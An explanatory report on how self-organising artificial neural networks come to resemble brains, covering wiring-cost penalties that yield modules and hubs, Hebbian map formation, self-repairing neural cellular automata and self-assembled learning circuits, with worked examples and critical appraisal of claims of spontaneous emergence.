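# Brain-like features in self-organising artificial neural networks, and what they show about learned representations

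## Artificial networks, brains and five kinds of resemblance

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple computing elements joined by adjustable connections. Training changes the strengths of these connections until the network can perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The idea grew out of brain research. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell in 1943 as a logic device that is either on or off. Most engineers since then have not tried to copy a brain, but some networks still develop structures that neuroscientists had already found in brains. A brain-like feature is a measurable property of an artificial network that matches one measured in brains, but the match alone does not show what caused it.

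In November 2023 the University of Cambridge announced that Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues had trained a small network on a simplified maze task, in which it had to remember a goal location and pick the step that led closer to it. They gave each element a fixed position in a virtual space and penalised long connections. The trained network had hubs, a few highly connected elements that pass information across the network, and modules, groups with dense connections inside and sparse ones between. The researchers had specified the positions and the distance penalty, but not the hubs or modules. A follow-up by the same group, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), found that comparison networks penalised only for connection strength also became modular, but less so.

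So "brain-like" is a claim about particular measurements, and it matters which ones.

### Units, weights and training

A *unit* is one computing element of an artificial network; this report uses *neuron* only for biological cells. A unit multiplies each input by the *weight* of the connection it arrived on, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. For example, with inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.2, and so is the output.

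The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's outputs, such as the 0.2 above, are from the wanted ones. Training by gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the step as Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the set of adjustable numbers, L is the loss and η is the step size. For the single unit above, with a squared-error loss, each weight changes by η × (target − output) × input. If the target is 1 and η is 0.1, the weights rise by 0.08 and 0.16, and the same inputs now give 0.60 even if the bias stays the same. In a network with several layers, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the error at the output to calculate a correction for each earlier weight. All weights start at random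 values, and a network that still has those values is called an *untrained network*.

*Regularisation* adds a second term to the loss that is unrelated to task performance. Sheeran and colleagues write the total as L_task + γ L_constraint, where γ sets how much the second term counts. If the constraint is the sum of all absolute weights, training tends to produce few and weak connections. If each absolute weight is also multiplied by the distance between the two units it joins, long connections add more to the loss than short ones of the same strength. The Cambridge networks used a constraint of this kind, with a further factor for how easily signals spread between the two units along all possible routes.

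Three network designs matter for what follows. In a recurrent network, activity at one moment becomes part of the input at the next, so the network can retain information from earlier inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. A transformer, the design behind current language models, computes how relevant other words in the text are to each word and mixes in information from them according to that relevance. This operation is called attention.

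Researchers can study a trained network much as physiologists study an animal, but with the advantage that they can read the activity of every unit. A *representation* is the pattern of activity by which a network carries information about its input or task. *Tuning* is how the activity of one unit or neuron varies with a stimulus or task variable. The variable need not be visible. For example, Yang and Wang describe a recurrent network, trained on 20 cognitive tasks, whose units fell into 12 clusters according to the tasks that engaged them. Some units or neurons respond to several variables at once, which is called *mixed selectivity*, and the Cambridge network had many such units. *Ablation* means switching off chosen units to see what the network can no longer do.

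### What neuroscientists have measured in brains

Most neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to a bar or edge at a certain tilt within a small region of the visual field. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found this by recording from single cells while projecting bars onto a screen in front of an animal, as *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* recounts.

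V1 is also a map whose surface preserves the spatial arrangement of the view in every mammal studied, according to *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*. In cats and primates, neurons tuned to the same orientation also sit together in columns 0.2 to 0.7 mm across. The preferred orientation changes smoothly from one column to the next and rotates around certain points like the vanes of a pinwheel. Rodents have no such pattern. In *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a "salt-and-pepper" layout in rodents, with neurons tuned to different orientations intermixed and only a weak tendency for close neighbours to prefer similar orientations.

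The inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, further along the visual pathway, contains patches of neurons that respond most strongly to faces. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* recorded from such patches in two monkeys, and every visually responsive site responded more to faces than to hands, bodies or objects where it tested these. Its selectivity index divides the difference between the face and non-face responses by their sum. The index averaged about 0.63 in the patch recorded in both animals, which corresponds to a face response roughly four times the non-face response. Humans have comparable areas. *A unified coding strategy for processing faces and voices* lists at least three that show up in functional MRI (fMRI), a scan that tracks brain activity through blood flow, including the best known, the fusiform face area.

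A *grid cell* is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular lattice across its environment. Rodents have grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Many neuroscientists connect them with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. The *language network* is a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, on the left side in most people, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

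The brain's wiring is modular and has what network scientists call the small-world property, which combines strong local clustering with short paths between any two points. Petermann and De Los Rios, in *Spatial small-world networks*, count the cerebral cortex among the systems with this property. They also suggest that where connections must be physically built, longer ones probably take more resources. The Cambridge group turned this consideration into a term in the loss.

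### Five ways of being alike

The simplest comparison is of *wiring*, meaning which elements connect to which and how strongly, regardless of the activity running through them. The Cambridge hubs and modules are resemblances in wiring, and they do not guarantee that the network's activity resembles a brain's. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes recurrent networks that were given the real spatial arrangement of human brain regions and trained on a cognitive task. These networks came to predict held-out fMRI activity, while networks without the spatial arrangement did not. Their wiring became brain-like before they could predict this activity, so for part of training they resembled a brain in their connections but not yet in their activity.

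*Spatial layout* is the arrangement of units or neurons in space. Units in an ordinary fully connected layer have no positions, so renumbering them and moving their weights accordingly doesn't change the computation. A researcher must therefore assign positions before such a layer can resemble the brain in layout. Convolutional networks differ because each unit's place in a layer corresponds to a place in the image. This gives them a map of the view like the visual cortex's before any training, so the map shouldn't be credited to learning. They lack the cortex's arrangement of neighbouring columns by orientation, because the order of the different feature detectors within a layer is arbitrary.

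Those same networks do develop edge detectors in their early layers, so they resemble brains in *single-unit tuning*. Animals can also have tuning without an ordered layout. Neurons in a rat's V1 are tuned to orientation but don't form a map as a cat's do. A network of edge-detecting units in no particular order is therefore fairly close to a rat's V1 but matches a cat's only in tuning, so how brain-like it is depends on the species used for comparison.

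Researchers can also compare a network with a brain by *population geometry*, meaning which stimuli evoke similar responses across the whole population. The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show the same stimuli to a network and an animal, and for each they compute how much the population's responses differ between every pair of stimuli. This gives two square tables of distances, which they then correlate. The two populations can differ in size, and no unit has to correspond to any neuron. Yang and Wang illustrate the distances with a network trained on handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit evoke more similar responses in its fourth layer than in its first, so the later layer's geometry is organised by category.

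The method compares only distances, so it can give a perfect score to two populations whose members are tuned quite differently. Here are two invented networks of two units each, with activity measured relative to a resting level.

| Stimulus | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face on the left | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Face on the right | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
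| House on the left | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| House on the right | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

In network A, one unit codes what the object is and the other codes where it is. In network B, both units have mixed selectivity, and neither tells faces from houses on its own. Network B is network A rotated by 45 degrees, so the distance between any two rows is the same in both networks. It is 2 when the stimuli differ in one respect and about 2.83 when they differ in both. A researcher with only the similarity score could not tell the networks apart, but a researcher looking for "face units" would find one in A and none in B.

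Unlike the previous four comparisons, *functional role* concerns what a unit or brain site does, which has to be tested by intervening. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit*, silencing face patches in two monkeys with a drug showed that the anterior patches needed input from the middle ones to respond to both faces and objects. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* links conscious face processing to some face-selective sites in the human fusiform gyrus, where electrical stimulation can make a face look distorted to the patient. Other face-selective sites did not show this link, so tuning alone did not establish a site's role. The matching test in a network is to ablate its face-tuned units and check whether it gets worse at faces in particular. If it does not, the network has the tuning of a face patch but not its functional role.

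An experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), described by Yang and Wang, makes that possibility plausible. Monkeys watched coloured moving dots and, depending on a cue, had to judge either the motion or the colour. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried strong signals about the feature the monkey was supposed to ignore, although that feature barely affected its choice. A recurrent network showed the same pattern, and analysis of its dynamics showed that the irrelevant signal was present in the activity but the network did not accumulate it into a decision. Finding colour signals in the network's units during the motion task would therefore show that they represent colour, but not that colour drove the choice.

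### How far units are from neurons

A network could in principle match a brain in all five respects, including the effects of ablation, and still have parts very unlike cells. The science historian Matthew Cobb, speaking to Quanta Magazine, calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Neurons send brief electrical bursts whose frequency and pattern carry information. Neurons come in many types and release different chemical transmitters, including neuromodulators, which spread widely and change how whole regions behave over seconds to minutes. A standard network has no obvious equivalent of neuromodulators. The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons with some 100 trillion connections and runs on about 20 watts.

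A deep network needs between five and eight layers of units to reproduce the input and output of one biological neuron. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), Beniaguev, one of the modellers who worked this out, says he had expected three or four to be enough. In the same article, Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggests that the result should make people rethink loosely equating biological neurons with artificial units. Comparisons between networks and brains don't always intend that equation. The fMRI comparison above took its spatial arrangement from the brain's regions rather than its individual cells.

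The wiring and learning rules also differ. Yang and Wang point out that connections in brains are usually sparse, whereas a standard recurrent network connects all its units to each other. Biological neurons mostly follow Dale's law, meaning that each neuron either excites its targets or inhibits them, while an artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. Backpropagation is the hardest part to reconcile with biology because correcting a connection requires precise information about weights further downstream, which neuroscientists generally think a synapse couldn't realistically have.

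How much these differences matter depends on the resemblance in question, and modellers can test this by adding some of the biology back. Sheeran and colleagues repeated their wiring experiment with spiking units, which build up charge, leak it over tens of milliseconds, and fire when they cross a threshold. The new task was to recognise spoken digits in English and German. The networks were only moderately accurate, scoring above 45% where guessing gives 5%, but those with the spatial penalty again became more modular than those without it. This resemblance therefore does not depend on using the simplest kind of unit. A spiking unit is still much simpler than a real neuron, as it has no dendrites and no chemistry, and an approximate form of backpropagation still set its weights.

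## Self-organisation and what the researchers supplied

The hubs and modules in the Cambridge networks are an example of *self-organisation*, in which repeated interactions or weight changes produce an ordered structure that no one specified directly. Brain development needs some process of this kind because, as von der Malsburg and Singer argue, genes cannot contain a full wiring plan for the cerebral cortex, which alone has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses.

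Whether a feature counts as self-organised depends on how it arose. An engineer can produce edge detectors, for example, by writing their weights by hand, or by training a network with a loss term that rewards units for responding to edges. The first is direct design and the second is training towards the feature itself, so neither is self-organisation. Edge detectors can also appear in the first layer as a side effect of training the network only to name objects, or without any task, when each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. Both of these cases fit the definition, but the task-trained network had more help, because the engineer gave it a goal and a procedure that adjusts every weight towards that goal.

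### Local learning rules

The idea of learning without a task is old. In *Self-organization of orientation sensitive cells in the striate cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) simulated a sheet of 338 units with random connections to a "retina" of 19 cells, and presented nine light bars to the retina. A connection strengthened when both its ends were active together (Hebbian learning). The total strength of the connections into each unit stayed fixed, so one could grow only if others shrank. Active units also excited their near neighbours and inhibited units further away. A unit that initially responded slightly more to one bar therefore strengthened its inputs from that bar, responded more strongly the next time, and drew its neighbours towards the same preference. The units became tuned to orientation, and nearby units had similar preferences.

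Every stimulus in this demonstration was a bar, so orientation was already in the data. Ralph Linsker's layered network of 1986 didn't have this weakness, because its input was random activity, with no images. Neighbouring units in the second layer received overlapping inputs, so their activity was correlated even though the input was noise. From these correlations, Hebbian learning in later layers produced first units with opposed centres and surrounds, then orientation-selective units.

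Linsker still had to choose some of his network's settings, including the constants that regulate each unit's total connection strength. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity* derives a general mathematical solution for the network and uses it to explain when changing these constants changes a unit's receptive field (the region and pattern of input it responds to). The choice of architecture can have an even greater effect. Adams and Harris (2014), in *A Proto-Architecture for Innate Directionally Selective Visual Maps*, found a patchy map of preferred movement directions in a simple network before any training or spontaneous activity had changed it. Only examining the untrained network could show that learning had not produced the map.

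Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map, from 1982, reduces map formation to a very short rule. Units sit on a line or grid, and each has a weight vector of the same length as the input. For each input x, the algorithm finds the unit c whose weights are closest to x, then moves the weights of c and its neighbours towards x:

w_i ← w_i + α · h(i, c) · (x − w_i)

Here α is the learning rate, and h is 1 for the best-matching unit and falls with distance from it on the grid. Suppose three units A, B and C stand in a row with single weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. They are out of order, because C's weight lies between those of A and B. Let α be 0.5, and let h be 1 for the best match, 0.5 for its direct neighbour and 0 for units farther away. For an input of 0.1, A is the best match because its weight is closest.

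- A moves to 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.15.
- B moves to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 0.475.
- C stays at 0.5.

The row is now 0.15, 0.475, 0.5, so one update has put it in order. In practice, the algorithm repeats the update for thousands of inputs while shrinking α and the neighbourhood.

No one programmed B to prefer middling values, but Kohonen did build in the rule that neighbours learn together, so it's not very surprising that they end up alike. More interestingly, when such maps are given inputs that vary in position and orientation, they share many detailed properties with the orientation columns of visual cortex. This similarity doesn't identify the brain's mechanism, since models with other assumptions, including purely geometric ones, produce similar maps.

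### Neural cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which sets each cell's next state based only on its own state and its neighbours'. Usually someone writes the rule and watches what pattern develops. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) instead chose a picture, such as a lizard, and trained a small neural network to serve as the rule that grows it from one cell.

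Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its visible colour, one marks whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so training can turn them into whatever signals help the growth. At each step, two fixed filters estimate how each number changes horizontally and vertically across the cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood. These estimates and the cell's own 16 numbers, 48 values in total, go into a network of about 8,000 parameters. Every cell uses the same network, which outputs a small change to the cell's 16 numbers. Each cell then has a 50% chance of applying its change, so the cells do not update in sync. Cells with no living cell nearby reset to zero.

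Mordvintsev and colleagues trained the automaton by running it from a single seed for a random number of steps, comparing the result with the target picture, and using backpropagation to correct the shared rule. This produced lizards, but when the researchers let the automata run for longer than in training, some patterns died out and others never stopped growing. To fix this, they kept a pool of 1,024 states. Each training run started from states drawn from the pool and put its results back, so the automaton often started from a lizard it had already grown and had to keep it intact.

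The researchers then took three models trained in this way, let each grow for 100 steps, and cut away different halves of the pattern or a square from its centre. None had been trained on deliberate damage. They reacted very differently, and the lizard regrew well. I would not call this regrowth wholly unprepared, because early in training the pool contained many incomplete and malformed lizards, and the loss favoured rules that repaired them. Training had therefore covered recovery from the automaton's own errors.

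In a further experiment, the researchers did train for regrowth, by erasing a random circle from three of the eight states in each batch. The resulting models were much more robust and, as a side effect, also recovered from rectangular cuts, which were not part of the training. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) reports a stranger side effect of training against damage, in which some animals trained to withstand damage to their eyes grew a third eye as a spare.

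A growth rule can repair damage it wasn't trained to repair. Sebastian Risi of the IT University of Copenhagen, interviewed in the same article, attributes this partly to the random updates, since a rule that works only when every cell acts on time would fail in training. He, Michael Levin and Ben Hartl tested the effect of noise with an automaton that also had a memory, so it could reproduce a pattern either by growing it or by storing it pixel by pixel. Training settled on storage unless there was noise, which brought the growth network into use. The automaton then learned a new target much faster by growth than it could by storage.

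Later automata differ in how directly their designers trained the repair:

- *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) adapts the training procedure so that damaged textures regrow, though less reliably as the damaged area gets larger. The same automata can join two textures smoothly without retraining.
- In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), the researchers trained each cell of a three-dimensional shape to report in which of six directions damage lay, if any. Recovery then meant adding cells in the reported directions until no cell detected damage. Here training supplied the damage sense and the designers wrote the repair procedure.
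- *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) uses one rule to grow all ten handwritten digits from the same seed, with a label that selects the digit. After a random half of the active pixels vanished, the digits recovered almost perfectly in 48 steps. Random loss leaves survivors all over the digit, so this is probably an easier test than cutting off one side.

Measurements made during repair can also reveal structure that the target picture used in training does not specify. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) used transfer entropy, a measure of how well one cell's past predicts another cell's future, to estimate which way information flowed between cells. After local damage, activity rose in a broad region around it. The estimated flow pointed inwards near the damage and outwards further away, in every shape tested.

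### A network that assembles its own learning circuit

The automaton's growth rule came from backpropagation, which returns error signals through exact copies of the forward weights. Backpropagation also requires a measure of how strongly each unit's output would react to a small change in its input. Earlier, more brain-like alternatives relax part of these requirements. In feedback alignment, for example, errors return through fixed random weights, but each forward unit still has its own partner in the feedback pathway. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) asked how such a circuit could form. PNAS published the final version in October 2026.

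Their building block, the Self-Assembling Motif (SAM), has two streams of units. The ascending stream carries the image from input to output, and the descending stream carries the error back. Connections within a stream drive activity, while connections between the streams only deliver signals that guide learning. All four sets of connections (up, down and the two crossings) start out random and can change. The streams can have different numbers of units.

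For each batch of images, activity first runs up to the output. The error there, calculated from the correct labels, then enters the top of the descending stream and runs down. Finally, every connection changes in proportion to the signal at its sending end times the signal that guides learning at its receiving end, minus a small decay. For the ascending weights W, leaving out a factor that blocks changes at inactive receiving units, this is

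ΔW = η (V̄e)aᵀ − γW

where a is the activity of the sending units, e is the error signal in the descending stream, V̄ is the set of crossings that brings this signal to the receiving units, η is the learning rate and γ the decay.

The crossings line up because the two connections between an ascending and a descending unit at the same level converge to the same strength. If v is the connection from the ascending unit to the descending one and v̄ is the connection back, each step adds the learning rate times the product of the two units' activities to both, and removes the same fraction γ of each. The difference v − v̄ therefore shrinks by the fraction γ at every step, whatever its starting value. If γ is 0.01, a difference of 1 falls to about 0.37 after 100 steps and to less than 0.01 after 500.

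That argument needs equal learning rates in both directions, but the most accurate networks seem to have used unequal ones. Liao and colleagues report that the crossings back to the ascending stream needed the largest rate, usually four times that of W, and that a four-layer network did best when the crossings in the other direction had the smallest rate. With unequal rates, v and v̄ could still agree up to a constant factor, but the proof as stated doesn't cover that case.

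For SAM to approximate gradient descent, the route down through the feedback stream must also match the route up. The researchers observe this match but don't prove it. In a network with three hidden layers, the mismatch fell on most layers during training, and the weight changes came to point in nearly the same direction as backpropagation's. In a run with four hidden layers, chosen to illustrate failure, the mismatch rose as training broke down, while the crossings stayed aligned. Tuning the learning rates can often prevent this. When both kinds of alignment hold, each weight change, apart from the decay, equals the ordinary gradient step multiplied by a matrix that learning has shaped. That matrix can stretch or shrink the step in some directions but can't turn it against the gradient.

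On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, SAM reached 51.91% accuracy, against 50.36% for backpropagation and 47.85% for feedback alignment. On handwritten digits, SAM scored 98.85% and backpropagation 98.44%. SAM was ahead of backpropagation on six of seven image sets and 0.05 points behind on the other, chest X-rays. I read this as a tie. The reported SAM results are the best from 64 combinations of learning rates, and such a search could account for small margins unless backpropagation had an equally thorough one. The networks were also weak by the standards of the field. *Rethinking Intelligence* (Liu, 2026) reports 87.96% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18, a convolutional network.

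The better evidence for self-assembly comes from freezing some of the connections at their random starting values. When only the ascending weights could change, the network did no better on CIFAR-10 than a purely linear model, at about 40%. Freeing the connections crossing back to the ascending stream raised this to roughly 46%, and the network matched backpropagation only when all four sets were free. So the network uses the structure that forms. Performance peaked when the feedback stream had five to eight times as many connections as the forward stream. Feedback connections also outnumber forward ones in parts of the visual system, for example by about ten to one between V1 and the thalamus.

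In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Huh (2026) doubts that SAM's learning rule is as uniform as the paper claims. A signal from elsewhere influences how connections within a stream change, whereas connections between streams follow ordinary Hebbian learning and do not contribute to firing. No one has yet directly shown that the cortex has connections of the second type. Huh also points out that SAM's feedback ignores whether a forward unit was active, that routing errors can build up with depth, and that the network finishes processing a still image before learning from it, while a brain receives continuous input.

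### An inventory for claims of spontaneous emergence

Saying that a feature "emerged spontaneously" is informative only alongside a list of what the researchers supplied. Six items cover most cases. The *data* can already contain the feature, as von der Malsburg's bars did, and the *objective* can reward it. The *architecture* can produce it before any learning. A *constraint*, such as noise or a penalty on long connections, can make it the optimal solution. The *starting weights* can place the network close to it. Researchers also *choose which runs and measures to report*, and a structure found in one run out of twenty is weaker evidence than one found in all twenty.

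| Supplied | Lizard automaton | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One target picture | Labelled images |
| Objective | Match the picture after growth | Reduce the error on the labels |
| Architecture | Grid, 16 numbers per cell, fixed local filters, one shared rule | Two layered streams, with crossings that do not drive activity |
| Constraint | Random updates, and erased circles in some experiments | Decay of all weights |
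| Starting state | One living cell, and a rule that at first changes nothing | Random weights in all four sets |
| Runs and measures | A few models per experiment, with the lizard as the example of untrained regrowth | Best of 64 learning-rate combinations, and one failed run shown on purpose |

The lizard's shape was the training target, so it is not emergent in any interesting sense. The researchers did not supply the growth process: which signals the 12 free numbers carry, in what order the parts form, and how growth stops. The automaton is evidence that local communication is enough to build and repair a given shape, but it is much weaker evidence about how animals evolved their shapes. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher at Lila Sciences, objects in Quanta Magazine that evolution did not start with an ideal fish as a target and then find a way to encode it.

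Liu writes that his network, LuminaNet, can construct and optimise itself "without any human interventions", but he supplied the loss, the optimiser, the four operations (split, grow, connect and prune) and the thresholds that decide which clusters they affect. The network starts as 12 clusters of units with no connections between them. One version grew to 106 clusters with 119 connections and reached 69.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing all those connections cut the accuracy to 32.71%, so the network depended on them. The paper also reports that feedback connections emerged spontaneously, but one of its rules creates a feedback connection whenever a later cluster's activity varies more than an earlier one's, so only their number and placement emerged.

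### Is a self-organised network a better model of the brain?

Liao argues in an MIT article, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026), that the brain has no outside designer, so a network's value to neuroscience should depend on how far it organises itself, including the machinery that adjusts its connections. The paper ranks methods by how much of the network organises itself. Backpropagation ranks low because only the weights do. SAM ranks higher because the learning circuit does too, although the researchers supply its two streams. Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, go further by dropping the streams. They start from a random pool of units in which an evolutionary process adds and removes connections, and the pool's weight changes come to align with the gradient. They still fix where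 the error enters and select circuits by task performance.

Liao and colleagues argue that "evolution did it" doesn't justify taking a learning circuit in the brain as given, because that answer would fit any circuit equally well and so explains none in particular. This seems right to me for theories of *learning*. If someone proposes that the brain uses a certain learning circuit, it is fair to ask how that circuit could develop.

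It is less convincing as a general standard. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that task-trained networks have been remarkably successful at capturing neural responses, and a model of what an adult brain computes need not also explain how the brain came to compute it. For example, Mante and colleagues compared a recurrent network with monkey prefrontal cortex, and researchers can test the network's explanation of the monkeys' choices regardless of how it got its weights. SAM scores high on the scale, but the evidence for it so far consists of image accuracy and gradient alignment. The SAM paper leaves a detailed analysis of the network's learned representations to future work and reports no comparison with recorded brain activity. A network could assemble itself entirely from local rules and still represent images very differently from a brain.

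## Wiring costs and the growth of modules and hubs

Unlike SAM, which had to build its own learning circuit, the Cambridge networks learned by ordinary backpropagation. Their designers added a penalty for wiring, which standard artificial networks don't have.

In 1992 Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan proposed that a bias towards short connections would lead a network to develop modules, separate groups of units that do different tasks. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested a related idea in 2013 by evolving networks in simulation. Selecting for both performance and low wiring cost produced modular networks, which selecting for performance alone rarely did. The result was similar when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length.

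In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023), Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues built a wiring cost into networks that learn a task, then measured both their wiring and their activity. They report that modules, short paths, spatial grouping of similar units and mixed selectivity all appeared in the same networks. If one cost produces all of these, it would connect several features of the brain that neuroscientists usually study separately.

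### The task and its penalties

The maze task requires a single decision. The network receives the goal location, which is one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid, for 20 time steps. The goal then disappears for 10 steps, and the two possible moves appear for the next 20. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The network has 100 recurrent units arranged on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. Every unit receives the input and contributes to the output, so no position is special at the start.

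Under the plain penalty on weights, Σ|W|, two connections of weight 0.5 each add 0.5 to the penalty, even if one has length 1 and the other length 4. Under the distance penalty, Σ|W|D, they add 0.5 and 2.0. Weakening the long connection therefore reduces the penalty four times as much as weakening the short one by the same amount. A long connection will survive training only if it improves task performance enough to offset its larger penalty.

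The full penalty also includes the factor for how easily signals spread, which network scientists call *communicability*:

L_total = L_task + γ Σ_ij |W_ij| D_ij C_ij, with C = exp(S^(−1/2) W S^(−1/2))

Here S is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total connection strength, which is used to stop a few very strong units from dominating. If A is the corrected weight matrix, its matrix exponential is the sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. A covers direct connections, A² covers two-step routes, A³ covers three-step routes, and longer routes count for less and less.

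For example, two units connected only to each other have a communicability of about 1.18, whatever the weight between them. In a group of four units, all joined to each other equally, any two have a communicability of only about 0.50, because each unit divides its traffic among three partners. The third factor therefore penalises exclusive links more heavily. A connection of weight 0.5 and length 1 adds about 0.59 to the wiring cost in the isolated pair and 0.25 in the group.

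The researchers trained 1,000 networks with the full penalty and 1,000 baseline networks with the plain penalty, over a range of penalty strengths γ. The baseline is sensible because its networks are also penalised for their weights and differ only in having no information about space or communication.

### Modules and short paths

Modularity is usually measured by Q. For a network divided into groups, Q is the share of connection weight that falls inside the groups minus the share expected if the connections were random but each unit kept its total strength. For example, if two equal groups have 80% of the weight inside them, random wiring would put 50% inside, so Q is 0.3. An algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest Q. It will usually find one with a positive Q even in a random network, so a positive Q means little without a comparison.

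Small-worldness compares two properties of the network with those of a random one. Clustering is how often two partners of a unit are also connected to each other, and path length is the average number of steps between units. The measure is

σ = (clustering / random clustering) ÷ (path length / random path length)

A network with twice the clustering of a random network and paths 1.25 times as long has a small-world coefficient (σ) of 1.6. Networks with σ above 1 conventionally count as small-world. But a network with four times the clustering of a random one and paths twice as long has a σ of 2, even though its paths aren't short, so high clustering alone can push σ above 1.

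In the preprint of the Cambridge study, the spatial networks were more modular than the baseline (Cohen's d = 1.07) and more small-world (d = 0.59). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By the conventions of psychology, the effect on modularity is large and the effect on small-worldness is medium.

The groups still overlap considerably. If both have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a randomly chosen spatial network would be more modular than a randomly chosen baseline network about 78% of the time, and more small-world about 66% of the time. Quite a few networks without spatial constraints therefore end up more modular than networks penalised for distance. Penalising distance makes a modular network more likely, but a network's modularity is poor evidence that distance was penalised.

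### The test for mixed selectivity

In the spatial networks, units that carried information about the goal also sat closer together than expected by chance. Unit positions played no part in training the baseline networks, so any such grouping there could arise only by chance.

To test for mixed selectivity, the researchers estimated how strongly each unit's activity depended on the goal and on the choice options, then correlated the two estimates across units. The correlation is negative if units specialise, because those that respond strongly to the goal respond weakly to the options, and near zero if each unit has its own arbitrary mixture of the two. The median correlation in the preprint was −0.057 for the spatial networks and −0.303 for the baseline.

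That is a clear difference, but a score near zero is weaker evidence of mixing than it sounds. If a quarter of the units responded only to the goal, a quarter only to the options, a quarter to both and a quarter to neither, the correlation would be zero, yet two thirds of the responsive units would be specialists. The test also doesn't distinguish units that add the two variables from units that respond to particular combinations of them. Responding to combinations would help here, because the right move depends on the goal and the options jointly.

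Mixed and specialised units can carry the same information, as they did in the two invented networks in the first section. The result is therefore about how the units divide the information, and doesn't show that the spatial networks carried any information the baseline networks lacked. Q, σ and the correlation also don't test whether a network uses the information its units carry, because researchers can calculate all three without switching off any units.

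### What a charge on distance produces by itself

Some of this modularity was inevitable, because penalising long connections makes a network's connections shorter, and a network with short connections will have clusters. An untrained lattice on the same 5 × 5 × 4 grid, with each unit joined equally to those directly beside, above and below it, has a Q of about 0.56 when divided into four blocks. This lattice has no task, memory or representations, so a high Q alone cannot show that modules emerged during training because they were useful.

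The spatial grouping of goal units is only slightly more surprising, because units that exchange strong signals tend to have similar activity, and here the strong connections are mostly between neighbours. However, the penalty doesn't determine which variable ends up grouped, so that depends on the task.

Small-worldness could be stronger evidence that a network's structure serves its task. A pure lattice has long paths because a signal must pass through every unit on the way, and a few long connections shorten them considerably. If these connections survive despite the penalty on their length, they probably help with the task. But small-worldness is the smaller of the two structural effects, and clustering alone can raise its score.

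Mixed selectivity seems to me the hardest of these findings to predict from a penalty on long connections. The penalty doesn't depend on the goal or the options, and it could just as well have produced two groups of specialised units in separate parts of the grid. The published abstract also describes the mixed code as energetically efficient. The researchers did not directly train the network for this, since the penalty applies to weights, not activity, although smaller weights generally lead to weaker activity.

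Sheeran and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the penalty's two factors by training further networks with only the distance factor or only the communicability factor. They measured the Shannon entropy of the weights, which is high when many connections share the total weight evenly and low when a few hold most of it. For four connections of equal weight, the entropy is 2 bits before any scaling for network size. If one connection has 97% of the weight and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

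Spatial networks ended with lower entropy than baseline networks, and among spatial networks, the more modular ones tended to have lower entropy. Modular baseline networks had high entropy. A plain penalty can therefore produce many kinds of modules, while the spatial penalty narrows them to a few arrangements that concentrate weight on predictable connections. Networks with the distance factor alone had the lowest entropy, so distance is enough to make the wiring this regular. Adding communicability seems to make it somewhat less regular.

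The task also weakens the tendency for shorter connections to carry more weight. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the total weight was −0.427 halfway through training and −0.284 by the end. The networks seem to have concentrated weight strongly in short connections at first, then shifted some of it to longer ones.

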